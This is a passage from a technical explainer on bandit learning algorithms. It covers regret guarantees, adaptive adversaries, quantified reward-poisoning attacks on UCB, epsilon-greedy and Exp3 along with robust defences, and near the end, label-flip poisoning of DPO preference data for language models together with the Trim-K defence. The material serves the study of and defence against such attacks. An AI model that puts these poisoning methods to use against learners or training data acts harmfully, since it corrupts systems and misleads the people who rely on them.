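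Exp3's guarantee limits how much the learner loses but doesn't ensure that it finds the best arm. Ma and Zhou give an example with two arms, where one arm's loss is always 1 and the other's is always 1 − 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.01 per round, so a learner that played the worse arm every time would have a regret of 100, well within Exp3's bound of 167.

The comparison is also limited to a single arm. If arm A pays 1 per round in the first half of the game and arm B pays 1 per round in the second half, either arm alone earns 5,000, while switching once earns 10,000. Auer and colleagues' 2002 paper includes a variant, Exp3.S, that competes with sequences that change arms a limited number of times.

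### Why rewards and losses behave differently inside the algorithm

A loss is 1 minus the reward, so regret is the same whether a learner works with rewards or losses, but importance weighting makes their estimates behave differently. Suppose Exp3 plays an arm with probability 0.1 and its reward is 0.9. The reward-based estimate is 9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 7.29. The loss-based estimate is 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.09. Both are correct on average, but the reward-based estimate has 81 times the variance. For an arm with a reward of 0.1, the loss-based estimate has 81 times the variance.

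The loss-based and reward-based estimates are both special cases of one formula. A learner that plays an arm with probability p can choose any baseline b and estimate the arm's loss ℓ as b + (ℓ − b)/p if it plays the arm and as b if it doesn't. The estimate's average is ℓ for any b, and its variance is (ℓ − b)² · (1 − p)/p. A baseline of 0 gives the loss-based estimate, and a baseline of 1 gives the reward-based one, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. A baseline of 1/2 has the smallest worst-case variance, a quarter of the worst case for the other two.

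Besides the difference in variance, an algorithm that minimises losses has to treat rewards as negative losses, and the inequality in the proof fails badly for large negative values. For example, if an arm chosen with probability 0.001 gives a reward of 1 and η = 0.0083, the arm's weight grows by a factor of about 4,100, but the inequality would limit that factor to 44. Positive losses don't cause this problem, because even a large one can only shrink a weight towards zero.

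Auer and colleagues' 2002 version of Exp3 works with rewards and plays a uniformly random arm in a small share of rounds, so that no arm's probability gets too close to zero. This extra exploration adds to the regret. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives that version's regret bound as √(7TK ln K), or about 312 for K = 2 arms and T = 10,000 rounds. Zimmert and Seldin use the baseline of 1/2, but only for arms whose probability is at least η², which keeps the negative estimates within the range their proof covers.

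A programmer who passes rewards to a version written for losses inverts the feedback, and the learner seeks out the worst arm.

Rewards and losses can also differ in how hard they are to learn from. *Gains and Losses are Fundamentally Different in Regret Minimization* (Kwon and Perchet, 2015) studies sparse problems, in which at most s of the K arms have a nonzero outcome in each round. For example, a user might click on only a few of the available advertisements (sparse gains), or network failures might affect only a few of the possible routes (sparse losses). Subtracting sparse losses from 1 gives rewards that are nearly all nonzero, so a result for one case doesn't carry over to the other.

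| Outcomes | Learner sees every arm's outcome | Learner sees only its own arm's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse gains | √(T ln s) | Between √(Ts) and √(TK) |
| Sparse losses | √(T · s · ln K / K) | Between √(Ts) and √(Ts · ln(K/s)) |

The table gives the order of the smallest achievable regret, as far as Kwon and Perchet could establish it. Suppose the learner sees every arm's outcome in each of 10,000 rounds, and one outcome per round is nonzero. For gains, the bound is 100 regardless of the number of arms. For losses, it is about 35 with 100 arms and about 19 with 1,000. More arms lower the bound for losses because the total loss across all arms is at most 10,000, so the best of 100 arms loses at most 100.

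This advantage of having more arms disappears in a bandit problem, where the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it plays. For sparse gains, Kwon and Perchet couldn't improve on the ordinary √(TK) bound, because the argument they used for losses requires estimates that are never negative.

### One learner for fixed and adversarial rewards

A learner that doesn't know how its rewards are generated can't easily choose between UCB and Exp3. If A and B give rewards with fixed probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, UCB's regret bound over a million rounds is about 279, while Exp3's is about 1,665. But UCB may get no reward at all against an adversary. One early solution was to play as if the rewards were drawn from fixed distributions, test that assumption continually and switch permanently to an adversarial algorithm if it failed. This added a logarithmic factor to the regret against an adversary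 and required knowing the number of rounds, T, in advance.

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, needs neither a test nor a switch. It estimates losses as Exp3 does but turns the totals into probabilities with a different formula:

p(a) = 4 / (η · (L(a) − x))².

Here x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η = 2/√t shrinks with each round t. The formula comes from Tsallis entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. An arm's probability falls with the square of its estimated disadvantage, whereas in Exp3 it falls exponentially.

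Zimmert and Seldin give a rough calculation of why this suits fixed rewards. After t rounds, an inferior arm's total loss is about Δt higher than the best arm's, so the formula plays that arm with probability about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about ln T / Δ² plays. Each play loses Δ, so the regret is about ln T / Δ, the same form as UCB's. With Δ = 0.3, Tsallis-INF would still play the worse arm with probability about 0.1% in round 10,000. An exponential rule with the same η would play it with probability around e^(−60), which is far too low to correct an early mistake.

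Apart from smaller terms, Tsallis-INF's regret is at most the sum of c√(p/t) over inferior arms and rounds, where c is a constant and p is the probability of choosing the arm in round t. With fixed rewards, where each inferior arm has a constant gap Δ, the regret also equals the sum of Δp. Subtracting this sum from twice the first bound gives a new bound on the regret, with terms 2c√(p/t) − Δp. Each term is at most c²/(Δt) whatever p is, so the terms for each inferior arm add up to at most about c² ln T / Δ over T rounds. An adversary's rewards may have no fixed gaps, but the first bound still gives regret of order √(TK).

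With the ordinary importance-weighted estimates, Tsallis-INF's full bounds for A and B are about 212 over 10,000 rounds and 292 over a million, close to UCB's 187 and 279. Against an adversary, its bound is 4√(TK) + 1, or about 567 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Exp3's bound of 167 is lower, but it requires choosing η based on T. With few arms, the reason to use Tsallis-INF is therefore its performance when the rewards are well behaved.

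Zimmert and Seldin also tested environments between the two extremes, where the arms' average rewards rise and fall together but the gap between them stays the same. UCB and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm based on past rewards and plays the arm with the highest draw, had almost linear regret in some of these environments. Both algorithms ignore when rewards arrived, so they can underestimate a good arm if they played it mostly when rewards were low. Tsallis-INF had only logarithmic regret. With fixed distributions and average losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB and Exp3.

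The same analysis covers fixed rewards that an adversary has altered within a corruption budget. *Multi-Play Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problem* (Nakamura, Kuroki and Chen, 2025) later obtained both kinds of guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, for decisions such as how many trucks to send along each route.

However, this result compares the learner with the arm that is best on average, not the arm that turns out best in a particular game. Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved in 2016 that no algorithm can have both the optimal guarantee for fixed rewards and the optimal high-probability guarantee against an adversary. When the adversary adapts to the learner, the same is true of guarantees on expected regret measured against the arm that turns out best.

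### When an early choice affects every later reward

Suppose arms A and B both give a reward of 1 in round 1. Both arms then give 0 in every later round if the learner chose A first, and 1 if it chose B. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that starts with A gets a total reward of 1, when starting with B would have given it 10,000. Its regret is still zero, because neither arm would have given a higher total on the rewards that actually occurred.

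Arora and colleagues define policy regret to capture this loss. Write r_t(a_1, …, a_t) for the reward in round t, which may depend on every choice so far. Ordinary regret is the largest value, over all arms a, of the average of

Σ [r_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) − r_t(a_1, …, a_t)],

so it replaces only the current choice and keeps the learner's real history. Policy regret replaces the history too:

Σ [r_t(a, …, a) − r_t(a_1, …, a_t)].

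Ordinary regret and policy regret agree if the adversary ignores the learner's choices. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adversary that reacts to them. A learner can lower its ordinary regret by provoking the adversary into making every arm equally bad.

Arora and colleagues use the first-choice example to show that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. The adversary can punish the arm the learner is most likely to choose first. With two arms, the learner starts with that arm with probability at least one half, so its policy regret is at least about T/2. Exploration doesn't help because the learner gets no information until after its first choice, which is the one that matters.

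They also describe an adversary aimed at Exp3. It copies Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to its current probability, so the arm Exp3 favours is always the worse one. The probabilities stay close to one half each, and with the value of η used above, Exp3 loses about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that plays A every time against the same adversary loses about 84. Each play adds exactly 1 to A's estimated total loss, because the estimate divides A's loss by its probability and the two are equal. The probability calculated for A therefore falls towards zero, and so does A's loss.

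### Adversaries with short memories

A learner can do better if its mistakes eventually stop affecting its rewards. Arora and colleagues consider adversaries with a memory of m rounds, whose rewards depend only on the learner's current choice and its previous m choices. Their method divides the game into batches, plays the same arm throughout each batch and gives the batch's average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm as the reward for a single round.

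The earlier example of a reacting opponent, which has a memory of one round, shows how this works. A and B pay 0.6 and 0.8 if the learner's previous choice was A, and 0 and 0.2 if it was B. B looks better in any single round, so Exp3 moves towards it and ends up earning about 0.2 a round. With batches of ten rounds, the comparison changes:

| Previous batch | Average reward if the next batch plays A | Average reward if it plays B |
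|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.20 |

A now looks better by 0.34 whatever came before, because only the first round of each batch depends on the previous one.

If the original algorithm has regret R(T) over T rounds, the batched version with batch size τ has policy regret of at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term reflects slower learning, since the algorithm gets only one piece of feedback per batch. The second covers the rounds at the start of each batch that still depend on the previous batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. For Exp3, the best batch size grows as T^(1/3), and the policy regret grows as T^(2/3). With two arms, 10,000 rounds, a memory of one round and batches of ten, the bound is about 1,995. A learner that always played B in the example would have a policy regret of about 4,000. Arora and colleagues show that batching also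 works for swap regret, which measures what the learner could have gained by replacing each arm, wherever it was played, with a chosen substitute.

They left open whether a better algorithm could reduce T^(2/3) back to √T. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) by more than logarithmic factors. In their problem, an adversary fixes the losses in advance, and the learner loses an additional 1 each time it changes arms. This is equivalent to an adversary with a memory of one round, since the learner's total loss in a round depends only on its current and previous choices.

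The proof hides a small gap, ε, between the arms' losses by making those losses move together. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) describes the idea with two arms whose losses follow the same random walk, except that one is shifted slightly up or down. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the walk and learns nothing about which arm is better. It has to switch to find out, and each switch reveals so little that it needs roughly 1/ε² switches. If ε is about T^(−1/3), the learner either switches about T^(2/3) times, with a penalty for each switch, or fails to find the better arm and loses about εT, which is also T^(2/3).

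An ordinary random walk would eventually carry the losses outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues instead use a walk whose position in any round is the sum of at most about log₂ T random steps, so it rarely strays far. Their result settles how fast the regret must grow, but the constants in the bound are tiny, so the proven minimum regret for two arms and 10,000 rounds is less than 1.

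If the learner could see every arm's loss after each round, its regret would grow only as √T even with switching costs. Dekel and colleagues believe the bandit problem with switching costs was the first known case in which seeing only the chosen arm's outcome makes regret grow faster with T. They also show that an adversary can force any learner with √T regret, including Exp3, to switch arms in a constant share of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If each switch costs 1, the total switching cost then grows much faster than √T.

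## How much false feedback can a learner withstand, and how little does an attacker need?

An attacker who falsifies a few hundred reports in a million rounds can make UCB play the wrong arm almost every time. A learner designed to tolerate up to C units of false feedback can limit the damage to roughly C per arm. Both results can hold for the same two arms because UCB rarely tries an arm that looks bad, while the more tolerant learner keeps trying it.

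### Why a few false reports are enough

Suppose an attacker wants a learner to play arm B, which succeeds 40% of the time, instead of arm A, which succeeds 70% of the time. The attacker is strong, meaning it sees the learner's choice and the true reward before deciding what reward to report.

The attacker could make B look better by reporting some of B's failures as successes. To raise B's reported mean above 0.7, it would have to add more than 0.3 on average each time the learner plays B. If the attack works, the learner plays B in nearly every round, so the attacker adds a total of about 3,000 to the rewards over 10,000 rounds.

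Making A look worse takes far fewer false reports. If the attacker reports every success of A as a failure, A's reported mean is 0 and B's is 0.4. UCB's guarantee then implies that it plays A at most about 350 times in 10,000 rounds. About 70% of those plays are successes, so the attacker falsifies at most about 245 reports, or about 365 over a million rounds. The learner loses about 2,900 in reward in the shorter game and 300,000 in the longer one.

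An attacker who changes the reward less on each play can end up changing it more in total. If the attacker lowers A's reported mean only to 0.2, the change is 0.5 per play instead of 0.7. But the apparent gap between A and B is half as large, so UCB may need four times as many plays of A to settle on B, and the upper bound on the total change rises to about 690.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can make UCB and epsilon-greedy choose a target arm almost every time without knowing any arm's true mean, and that the total change to the rewards grows only as ln T over T rounds. An attacker that knew the means could subtract slightly more than the gap between a better arm's mean and the target's from every report on that better arm. One that didn't know them could subtract the same constant from every report on the non-target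 arms, but this works only if the constant exceeds the largest such gap, and too large a constant changes the rewards more than necessary.

Their attacker instead keeps its own record of the true rewards. Whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker reports a number just low enough to push that arm's reported average below the target's by a safety margin of 2β(n). Here n is the number of times the learner has played the target arm, and

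β(n) = σ√((2/n) · ln(π²Kn²/(3δ))),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and δ is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts. The margin allows for sampling error in the target's average and shrinks as the learner plays the target more.

An attacker can't stop epsilon-greedy from exploring at random, but it can make the learner pick the target whenever it isn't exploring. If the exploration rate falls as 1/t, the learner explores only about ln T times in T rounds, and the total amount by which the attacker must alter rewards grows at the same rate. A learner that keeps exploring 10% of the time takes more corruption to mislead, because it keeps sampling A. With two arms, it tries A about 50,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker has to hold A's average down throughout.

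In simulations with a gap of 0.1, the attack made epsilon-greedy play the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without it. In another simulation, UCB played the target arm in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the total change to UCB's rewards came near the start. If σ is 0.1, UCB's bonus for an arm with two plays is about 0.85 even in round 10 million. A single false reward that puts the arm's average more than that far below the target's can therefore keep UCB from playing that arm in the remaining rounds.

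That trick works only if the attacker can report arbitrarily low rewards. Jun and colleagues note that bounded or discrete rewards need a separate analysis. With rewards of 0 and 1, the attacker can't report anything below 0, so UCB still tries A occasionally and the attacker has to keep falsifying the rewards.

### Attacks that don't depend on the algorithm

An attacker doesn't have to know which algorithm the learner uses. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attacker that estimates the gap between the target and the arm just played, adds a confidence margin for each of the two arms, and subtracts the total from the reward the learner sees. The target then appears to be the best arm. A learner with logarithmic regret on every ordinary problem also has logarithmic regret on this one, so it plays the other arms only about ln T times.

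In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the general attack changed rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack did against epsilon-greedy, and by much more against UCB.

Liu and Shroff also consider a news website that records clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night. In the evening, an attacker edits the log, making the smallest changes, measured by the sum of their squares, that give the target article the highest score. Finding these changes is a standard optimisation problem. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 logged rounds, the attack worked every time against epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the size of the logged rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

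All these attacks depend on lowering rewards. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) cites a 2020 proof by Zhe Feng, David Parkes and Haifeng Xu that UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are robust if the attacker can't lower the reward of the arm the learner plays. A seller who can only add fake praise for his own product is therefore less able to mislead the learner than one who can also add fake complaints about competing products.

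### Can the learner notice the attack?

Wang and colleagues propose a test for suspicious, sudden drops in an arm's reported rewards. After each round, the learner computes an interval of ±β(n) around the arm's current average, where n now counts that arm's plays. If the reports are uncorrupted, all of the arm's intervals should contain its true mean, so the learner raises an alarm if no number lies in all of them. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

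If UCB's first reward from the first arm it plays exceeds the target arm's true mean by more than β(1), an attacker can't push that arm's average below the target's without moving it far enough to be detected. An undetected attack then almost certainly fails or requires a large total change to the rewards. If the first reward is lower, Wang and colleagues give an attack that probably succeeds undetected. For some learners that randomise more heavily, they construct attacks that almost always succeed undetected.

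The test offers much less protection when rewards are 0 or 1. With two arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 3.1σ, or about 1.6 with the usual σ of 1/2 for such rewards. No reward can exceed the target's mean by more than 1, so the condition for the learner's protection never holds.

A test of this kind also detects only changes over time. If the attacker reports every play of A as a failure from the first round on, A's average is always 0 and every interval contains 0, so the test misses the attack. It also misses a bug that inverts every report from the start.

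### Regret that grows with the corruption

Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme introduced robust algorithms for this problem in 2018. Their attacker is weak, meaning that it commits to a change for every arm before the learner chooses. Jun and colleagues point out that the budget also works differently, because each round uses up an amount equal to the attacker's largest change to any arm, even if the learner plays a different one. Keeping A's reports at 0 in every round would then use about 7,000 of the budget over 10,000 rounds. A weak attacker can avoid using most of that if it can predict when the learner will play A, so the learner has to randomise.

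Their algorithm eliminates arms that look inferior, but it uses wider confidence intervals to allow for false reports and runs several layers of elimination. It doesn't need to know C. According to Di and Gu, its regret is the regret without corruption multiplied by a factor of about KC. In 2019, Anupam Gupta, Tomer Koren and Kunal Talwar presented an algorithm to whose regret corruption adds only about KC. It works in phases and avoids dropping a good arm too early. With two arms, a corruption-free regret of 187 and C = 50, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the first algorithm's bound is 18,700, which is more than a learner can lose in 10,000 rounds, while the second's is 287.

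No algorithm can avoid an added term that grows with C. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. A strong attacker with a budget of 50 reports 0 the first 50 times the learner plays the good arm. Until then every report is 0, so the learner cannot tell which arm is good. If the learner is deterministic, the good arm may be the last to reach 50 plays, by which point the learner has played the other nine at least 50 times each and lost at least 450. Randomising can at most halve this loss if the good arm's position is random. Di and Gu credit Ilija Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) with the corresponding lower bound for linear bandits, which is of order dC and already holds for d unrelated arms.

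### A robust algorithm step by step

Xu and colleagues make Thompson sampling robust by giving every arm the benefit of the doubt. The learner chooses an allowance, which should be at least C, and repeats these steps:

1. For each arm, add up its reported rewards, add the whole allowance to this sum, and divide by one more than the number of plays, n.
2. Draw a random number from a normal distribution with that centre and a variance of 1/(n + 1).
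3. Play the arm with the highest draw.
4. Add the reported reward to that arm's sum.

Suppose the allowance is 50 and the attacker has used a budget of 50 to erase arm A's successes. The table compares the centre of each arm's distribution with and without the allowance.

| Arm and plays | True successes | Reported successes | Ordinary centre | Robust centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 plays | 70 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
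| B, 100 plays | 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| B, 200 plays | 80 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Ordinary Thompson sampling would settle on B. The robust version also ranks B higher after 100 plays of each, but B's share of the allowance shrinks as the learner plays it, and by 200 plays A is ahead. The attacker can't prevent this because it can remove at most 50 from A's sum, and the learner has already added 50, so A's centre is never lower than uncorrupted rewards alone would make it.

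This is also why the damage adds a separate term to the regret. The learner keeps returning to an inferior arm until the allowance divided by that arm's number of plays falls below the gap Δ. That takes about C/Δ plays, each losing Δ, so the extra loss is about C. An attacker who uses the budget to raise B's rewards instead can roughly double that loss. Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(KT ln K) + KC + K when the allowance equals C.

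A learner that doesn't know C can set the allowance to √(T ln K / K). With two arms, this is about 59 for 10,000 rounds and 589 for a million. The regret then stays of order √(KT ln K) as long as the true corruption is no larger than the allowance. If it is larger, the bound gives no guarantee.

### Why both kinds of result can be true

Liu and Shroff conclude that no robust bandit algorithm can be immune to their attack. They attribute the contrast with Lykouris and Gupta to timing, because their own attacker acts after seeing the learner's choice. But timing can't fully explain the contrast, since Xu and colleagues' learner also survives a strong attacker. The remaining difference is how much regret the learner accepts when there is no attack.

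Suppose a learner's regret with honest reports is at most R on every pair of arms. If an attacker reports every play of A as a failure, the apparent gap is 0.4, so the learner plays A at most R/0.4 times. The attacker changes the reward by 0.7 per play of A on average, or by at most 1.75R in total. If R = 100, an attacker can make the learner favor the worse arm with at most 175 units of corruption, whatever algorithm the learner uses. A learner that can withstand 1,000 units must have a regret of nearly 600 on some pair of arms even without an attack.

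With an allowance of 50, robust Thompson sampling plays B about 167 times before giving up on it, even if every report is true. UCB gives up sooner, which helps only if nobody tampers with the reports.

For corruption of order ln T, protection adds little regret compared with the loss it can prevent. Over a million rounds, 365 false reports are enough to steer UCB to the attacker's chosen arm, which causes regret of about 300,000. A learner designed to tolerate 365 false reports has a regret bound of about 1,900, leaving out the constant. A designer who expects interference on that scale should clearly use such a learner, but has to guess the scale first.

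### Counting in true or observed rewards

The size of a robustness guarantee also depends on which rewards are used to compute regret. The difference can be large for Tsallis-INF, which handles both fixed and adversarial rewards. For a weak attacker, let C be the sum over rounds of the largest change it makes to any arm's reward in that round.

Tsallis-INF's observed regret is the regret it would compute from the reports. Over the whole game, this can differ from the true regret by up to 2C, because in any round the attacker can both lower the report for the best arm and raise the report for the arm the learner plays.

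Write S for the sum of the terms c√(p/t) that bounds the algorithm's observed regret R′, and D for the true regret, which is the sum of the terms Δp. Then R′ ≤ S and R′ ≥ D − 2C. For any positive number λ,

R′ = (1 + λ)R′ − λR′ ≤ (1 + λ)S − λD + 2λC.

Let L be the bound without corruption. Maximising each term over p, as in the proof for honest rewards, turns the right-hand side into (1 + λ)²L/(4λ) + 2λC. With the best choice of λ, this gives

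observed regret ≤ L + √(2LC), and so true regret ≤ L + √(2LC) + 2C.

With L = 300, which is close to the algorithm's bound for A and B over a million rounds, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| Corruption C | Bound on observed regret | Bound on true regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,070 | 3,070 |
| 10,000 | 2,750 | 22,750 |

The left-hand bound counts observed rewards, so it can be lower than the unavoidable loss of order C, which counts true rewards. Observed rewards are the right measure only if the attacker changes what the learner actually earns. If it changes only the reports, √C is no longer achievable.

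### Arms that share information, and noisy outliers

In a linear bandit, where d numbers describe each arm, a false report about one arm also distorts the learner's estimates for similar arms. The standard defence is to give less weight to reports about arms unlike those the learner has already tried, because a single false report about such an arm can do the most damage. For rewards that follow a fixed linear rule, this gives a bound of d√T + dC up to logarithmic factors, which Di and Gu attribute to a 2022 paper by He and colleagues. This bound matches the proven minimum. The bound for a 2021 algorithm had a corruption term of d^(3/2) · C rather than dC. With d = 10 and C = 1,000, that term is about 31,600, compared with 10,000 for the newer bound.

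When an adversary also sets the true rewards, the weak and strong attackers differ more. A 2024 algorithm by Liu and colleagues had a leading term of √(d³T) against strong attackers, or about 31,600 for d = 10 and a million rounds. Di and Gu (2026) reduce this to d√T, or 10,000, for general sets of arms. Their method first replaces the full set with a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so it is impractical for large d. They leave an efficient algorithm as an open problem. The learner must also know C in advance.

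Honest rewards can contain extreme values, for example in finance, and a learner can easily mistake them for corruption. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, handle both problems together. They assume only that the average of |noise|^m is finite for some m between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite. Their learner fits its estimates with the Huber loss, which grows as the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This keeps any single report from shifting the estimate very far, whether an attacker or random noise made it extreme. The learner also scales down errors more when C is large.

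For C of at least 1, their regret bound is of order

d · T^(1/m) + d · T^((2−m)/(2m)) · C,

again up to logarithmic factors. At m = 2 it reduces to d√T + dC. At m = 1.5 and T = 1,000,000, the first term rises tenfold, from 1,000d to 10,000d, and each unit of corruption adds 10d instead of d. In this bound, heavy-tailed noise makes false reports more damaging as well as making learning slower. Tani and Futami also keep the computation per round constant, where an earlier method had to process all past observations again each time.

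### Steering a learner that has low regret

An attacker may care only about which arm the learner plays. When the true rewards have fixed means, a learner with low true regret cannot play an inferior target arm often, because each play adds the same amount to its regret. This guarantee fails when an adversary sets the true rewards, because the gap between the target arm and the best arm can then be as small as 1/√T, so playing the target arm in all T rounds would add only √T to the regret.

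Ma and Zhou give an attack on any learner with regret of order T^α, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1. The attacker only has to know α or an upper bound on it. In the easier case, the target arm's reward is always at least some fixed ρ. The attacker leaves that arm's rewards alone and reports 0 for every other arm. Each play of another arm then adds at least ρ to the learner's apparent regret, so the learner can make only about T^α/ρ such plays, and the attacker changes the reward by at most 1 each time.

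If the target arm sometimes gives zero reward, lowering the other arms' reported rewards to 0 isn't enough. The attacker also raises the target's reported rewards to a small minimum that shrinks over time. For Exp3, this minimum can be t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. The total change to the rewards grows as T^(3/4), so the average change per round shrinks toward zero. Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that works without knowing the algorithm must make a total change of at least order T^α against some learner. Their attack matches this bound in the easier case, but not in general.

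The better the learner's regret guarantee, the less an attacker needs to corrupt the rewards. Attacking Exp3, whose regret is of order √T, takes far more corruption than attacking UCB, which takes only a logarithmic amount.

Ma and Zhou tested the attack on Exp3 and on ExpRb, a robust version from 2020 that requires an assumed corruption budget. One of the two arms always gave a reward of 0.5 and the other always gave 1. Over a million rounds, the attacker tried to make the learner play the worse arm. Without an attack, Exp3 played that arm 1.5% of the time.

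| Learner | Corruption budget it assumed | Rounds on the target arm | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | None | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| ExpRb | 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| ExpRb | 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

In every run against ExpRb, the attacker used more than the budget the learner had assumed, so these results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee. They show that assuming a budget helps little when the attacker can exceed it. Assuming a larger budget did raise the amount the attacker needed, from about 0.02 per round to 0.37.

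In a harder test, the target arm always gave a reward of 0 and the other arm always gave 1. The attacker still got Exp3 to play the target arm 92.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% without the attack, by changing the rewards by a total of about 114,000.

### When most reports are false

When the feedback is inverted in every round, the corruption C equals the number of rounds T. A regret bound with an added term of order C then allows a loss in every round, so any learner satisfies it.

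Robust Thompson sampling can account for this possibility with an allowance of 10,000 in a game of 10,000 rounds, but the allowance then outweighs the reports, and the learner mostly plays whichever arm it has played less. It plays B about 5,400 times and A about 4,600 if the reports are fully inverted, and the reverse if they are accurate. This is nearly the same as choosing by coin toss, which the two-worlds argument identifies as the strategy with the best worst case.

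A budget measures the total change to the feedback, but not which reports are changed. Randomly flipping about 2,000 of 10,000 reports (20%) only slows UCB down, while an attacker who chooses which reports to falsify needs at most about 245 to make UCB prefer B.

### Flipped preferences

In a duelling bandit, the learner picks two arms and is told only which one won, instead of receiving rewards. An attacker falsifies a report by swapping the winner and loser. According to Di and Gu, researchers extended the weighting defence for linear bandits to duelling bandits in 2025.

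Developers also train language models on comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, labelled to show which one people preferred, and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can flip up to K labels in a fixed set of N pairs. (K here is the maximum number of flips, not the number of arms.) The defender knows K but not which labels are false, and has no clean data to compare them with.

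They analyse log-linear models, in which each answer is described by a list of numbers and its probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those numbers. Let v be the difference between the two answers' lists, β the strength of the DPO adjustment, and q the probability that DPO's formula currently gives to the correct label. The correct label contributes −β(1 − q)v to the gradient, and the flipped label contributes βqv. Flipping a label therefore always changes the gradient by βv, whatever the model has learned so far. At q = 0.9, the correct label contributes −0.1βv and the flipped label contributes 0.9βv.

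The defender can therefore work out in advance how much damage each flip could do. Each pair's score is the length of βv, which is the same whether or not the pair's label is false. The method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

For example, an attacker can flip up to 100 of 10,000 pairs, the 100 highest scores are all 0.2, and no other score exceeds 0.05. With ordinary DPO, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 100 × 0.2/10,000 = 0.002. After trimming, flips can shift it by only about 0.0005. But removing 100 pairs also changes the gradient, and the general formula from Yang and colleagues gives a limit of 0.0025 for that change. The combined worst case is 0.003, compared with 0.002 with no defence.

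For any set of scores, the method's general formula never gives a lower limit than the simple calculation for undefended DPO. The actual loss from trimming can be much smaller than the formula allows, particularly if the model can learn the same thing from the remaining pairs. In tests on three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found hard trimming most useful when the flipped labels were on high-scoring pairs. Their proofs don't cover the neural networks that developers train, although the team did some preliminary tests with small nonlinear models.

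If every label is flipped, the scores are unchanged and the defence has nothing to work with.

### Paying for a few true rewards

Verification, in which the learner can pay to see the true reward in rounds of its choice, removes the dependence on C. Anshuka Rangi and colleagues studied it as a defence against reward poisoning in 2022.

The simplest method is to verify the first n plays of each arm, choose the arm with the higher verified average and ignore all later reports. For A and B, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of choosing the wrong arm to exp(−0.09n), which is below 1 in 10,000 with 103 verified plays of each arm. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner then loses about 31 while testing B and at most 0.3 on average from a wrong choice. Over a million rounds, it needs 154 verified plays of each arm to keep the average loss from a wrong choice within 0.3.

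The learner uses only the rounds it verifies, so the result is the same whether the attacker falsifies every report, inverts them all or does nothing. For the same reason, the attacker gains nothing from knowing which rounds the learner will verify.

These numbers assume that the learner knows the gap is at least 0.3. If it doesn't, it can keep verifying rewards until the two arms' confidence intervals no longer overlap, which takes more checks, but the number is still proportional to ln T/Δ². Either way, the true means must stay the same after the checks stop, and the attacker must not be able to tamper with the verified rewards.

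If a learner knows that the reports flip at a fixed rate of either 20% or 80%, it needs only 52 checks over 10,000 rounds to tell which rate applies. The learner here needs 206 because it assumes nothing about how the reports relate to the truth.

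## Can an opponent exploit a learner that has no regret?

An opponent can exploit many no-regret learners without falsifying rewards, because the rewards depend on the opponent's moves as well as the learner's. An opponent who understands the learner can let one arm build up a record of high rewards and then profit while the learner is slow to react. A stronger guarantee, no swap regret, limits what the opponent can gain this way, but a learner needs more rounds to achieve it.

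### Learners that follow the running totals

An arm's cumulative reward is the sum of its rewards in all rounds so far, including rounds when the learner didn't play it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) defines a learner as γ-mean-based if it plays an arm with probability at most γ whenever that arm's cumulative reward is more than γT below another arm's, where T is the number of rounds. A learner is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows.

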